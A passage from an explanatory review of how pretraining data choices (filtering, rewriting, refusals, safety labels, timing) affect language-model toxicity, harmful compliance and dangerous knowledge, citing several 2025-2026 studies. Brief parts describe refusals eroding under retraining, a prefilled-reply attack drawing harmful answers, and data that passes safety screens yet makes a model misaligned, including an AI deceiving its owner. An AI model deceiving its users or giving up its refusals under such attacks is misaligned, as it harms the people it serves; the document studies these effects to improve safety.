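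The refusals and articles teach a model how to behave, so the improvement they brought is evidence that teaching helps, not that filtering hurts. The researchers added each kind of text to the filtered corpus, so it is unclear whether it would have worked as well with unfiltered text. Marking unsafe passages during pretraining and steering the model away from the marker when it generates text reduced the rate further, to 8.4%. Introducing the markers only during later tuning left the rate at about 30%.

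Before the mathematics training, all the tuned models complied with almost no harmful requests. The choice of pretraining text therefore made little difference on this test for a developer who keeps control of a model and doesn't retrain it. The choice matters more for models with open weights, which anyone can retrain.

Rewriting can also reduce toxic output. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model find and rewrite only the toxic passages in a corpus. They report that models trained on the rewritten corpus were less toxic.

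### When to apply the measures

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the rewritten text and refusals from Maini and colleagues' project to train models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the other material after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never, and used only safe text until then.

With ordinary text generation, the models that got the material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest when pretraining ended, and the model that never got it was the least safe. After further training on mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. Starting immediately was best only with the search procedure that avoids the marker for unsafe text, perhaps because a model needs long training with the marker to learn what it means.

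This supports the earlier finding that safe text alone is not enough, although the two teams share members and none of the four settings used unfiltered text. Training on safe text alone also seems to have left the model with less knowledge. It correctly answered 6.0% of the questions on TriviaQA, a factual test, compared with 12.7% for the model that had the rewritten text from the start. Sam and colleagues note that models given the added material earlier were also trained on more of it, so the effects of timing and quantity cannot be fully separated.

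Safety text can help even when it is added late in pretraining. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) added 219 million tokens of it to the last part of a model's pretraining. On one test, the model scored 35 on a measure of how far its refusals later eroded, compared with 51 for a model trained on ordinary web text instead.

### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering has worked better against dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, wanted to release a model without specialised biology knowledge relevant to weapons. The stricter of their two filters removed every document that contained at least two terms from a technical list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did poorly on a test of the unwanted knowledge but as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects.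 They also resisted relearning the material through 10,000 steps of training on it, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards.

Filtering was durable here but had done little in the experiments with toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this is because filtering can remove knowledge but not tendencies. They reason that a precise scientific fact appears in few documents, and a model that hasn't read them can't easily work it out. Rudeness and compliance with harmful requests don't depend on any rare fact, so a model could pick them up from ordinary text or a few later examples. In support, they tested several of Maini and colleagues' models and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist retraining better than the unfiltered ones.

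The proposal fits several of the other results. Rathi and Radford filtered out medical text, and their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted such text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. The filtered model also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did, the opposite of what happened with toxicity. The 2023 losses in toxicity detection fit too, because recognising veiled hate takes knowledge. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the clean model initially produced less toxic output, but supervised fine-tuning removed that advantage, as one would expect if filtering changes a tendency only superficially.

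But filtering does affect a model's tendencies before later training, since the strictest threshold in the 2023 experiment halved toxic output. Filtering can also fail to remove knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which it was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss and for some narrow scientific topics. The review otherwise supports the proposal, but it shares its first two authors with *Deep Ignorance*, so it is not independent confirmation.

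None of these studies compared the two kinds of filter on the same model with the same attacks. The toxicity experiments used models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, while the biology experiment used larger models, removed a different share of the text and ran different tests. The distinction between knowledge and tendencies is the best explanation so far, but a direct comparison is still needed to test it.

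### Harms that a toxicity score does not cover

A corpus can have a low toxicity score because the classifier doesn't detect the harm it contains. Celadon, for example, has no category for personal data or pornography. The developers of the language model Beam use separate filters for both and plan to add detectors for other individual harms (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). A toxicity filter can't replace these separate filters. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text, were 1.4 to 1.9 times as likely as average to contain personal information, but this was not true in C4.

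Dangerous technical information is often written in polite prose. A research paper on how a virus spreads would probably score 0 in all of Celadon's categories. To find such documents, O'Brien and colleagues needed their list of technical terms and, for their second filter, a classifier trained on examples labelled by experts.

A model can also combine harmless facts into a harmful answer. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using an invented world of drugs and their effects. They trained a small model (135 million parameters) on text stating which drugs had dangerous side effects, as a patient leaflet might, but never on answers to how to cause those effects. When the researchers supplied the first word of the reply, the model gave the harmful answer up to 31% of the time. After further training on harmless data, the rate was 43%.

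Removing every mention of dangerous effects brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73% to 54%. Rewriting the harmful answers as warnings left the rates at 43% and 62%. The world in this experiment is too simple to show how often real models make such inferences. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports a similar problem in image generators, which produced some unsafe pictures even when their training data contained none.

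Text can also shape a model's behaviour without containing toxicity or dangerous facts. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that training text about AI systems affects how a model behaves, and that adding invented documents about well-behaved AI improved its behaviour. A polite story about an AI that deceives its owner contains nothing a toxicity classifier is designed to flag. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

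### Removing, labelling or keeping toxic text

Removing toxic text is the best-supported choice for a model that people will use without further tuning, since it clearly reduces toxic output. But it also weakens the model's general ability somewhat and removes some text by and about minorities. For a model that will moderate content, the evidence supports keeping toxic text.

The case for broad removal is weaker for a chatbot that will be tuned to refuse harmful requests. Training only on the safest text didn't help in either study that tried it, while training on rewritten text and refusals did. A developer can reasonably keep mild material and remove or rewrite only the worst. But these results don't justify adding abuse to a corpus. Li and colleagues' 10% is far more than most filters would flag in web text, and they say developers should determine the right share by experiment.

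Labelling toxic text keeps it in the training data, but the benefit depends on using the labels when the model generates text. Li and colleagues tested two methods that tell the model how toxic each text is during pretraining and later prompt it for non-toxic text. The methods cut toxicity from 41 to 22 and 19 on ToxiGen, but only from 31 to 28 and 30 on RTP. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues inserted the label "safe" or "unsafe" after every passage of up to about 100 words. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model resisted attacks better than both an ordinary model and Maini and colleagues' model, but they were testing their own method, and no other team has repeated the result yet.

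Dangerous technical knowledge and illegal material should be removed with purpose-built filters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers share such filters for child sexual abuse images and instructions for biological weapons, because no developer benefits from this material in a corpus.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the largest models. A filter can't make a huge corpus as clean as a small experimental one. If 1% of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens is toxic and the filter catches 80% of it, 30 billion toxic tokens remain, more than the entire training set of any model in Li and colleagues' experiment. That may be enough for a large model to learn to recognise toxicity, or to produce it. Casper and colleagues list whether larger models need more thorough filtering as an open question. *A Bitter Lesson for Data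 Filtering* (2026) suggests that filtering stops mattering for general performance once a developer has enough computing power, but its experiments didn't test safety or include any tuning after pretraining.

The effect of Celadon on a trained model is also unknown. Arnett and colleagues present their method as a way to reduce unwanted behaviour, but they tested only the classifier and noted that the effects of such filters need more research. Langlais and colleagues report that Common Corpus was filtered with Celadon before its release, but they did not compare models trained on the filtered and unfiltered versions. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison by December 2026. It would need at least three models, one trained on the original text, one on the text with Celadon's warnings and rewrites, and one on the text with the flagged passages removed. Human raters or a different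 classifier would have to judge the models' output, because Celadon would miss the same things there as it had in the corpus.
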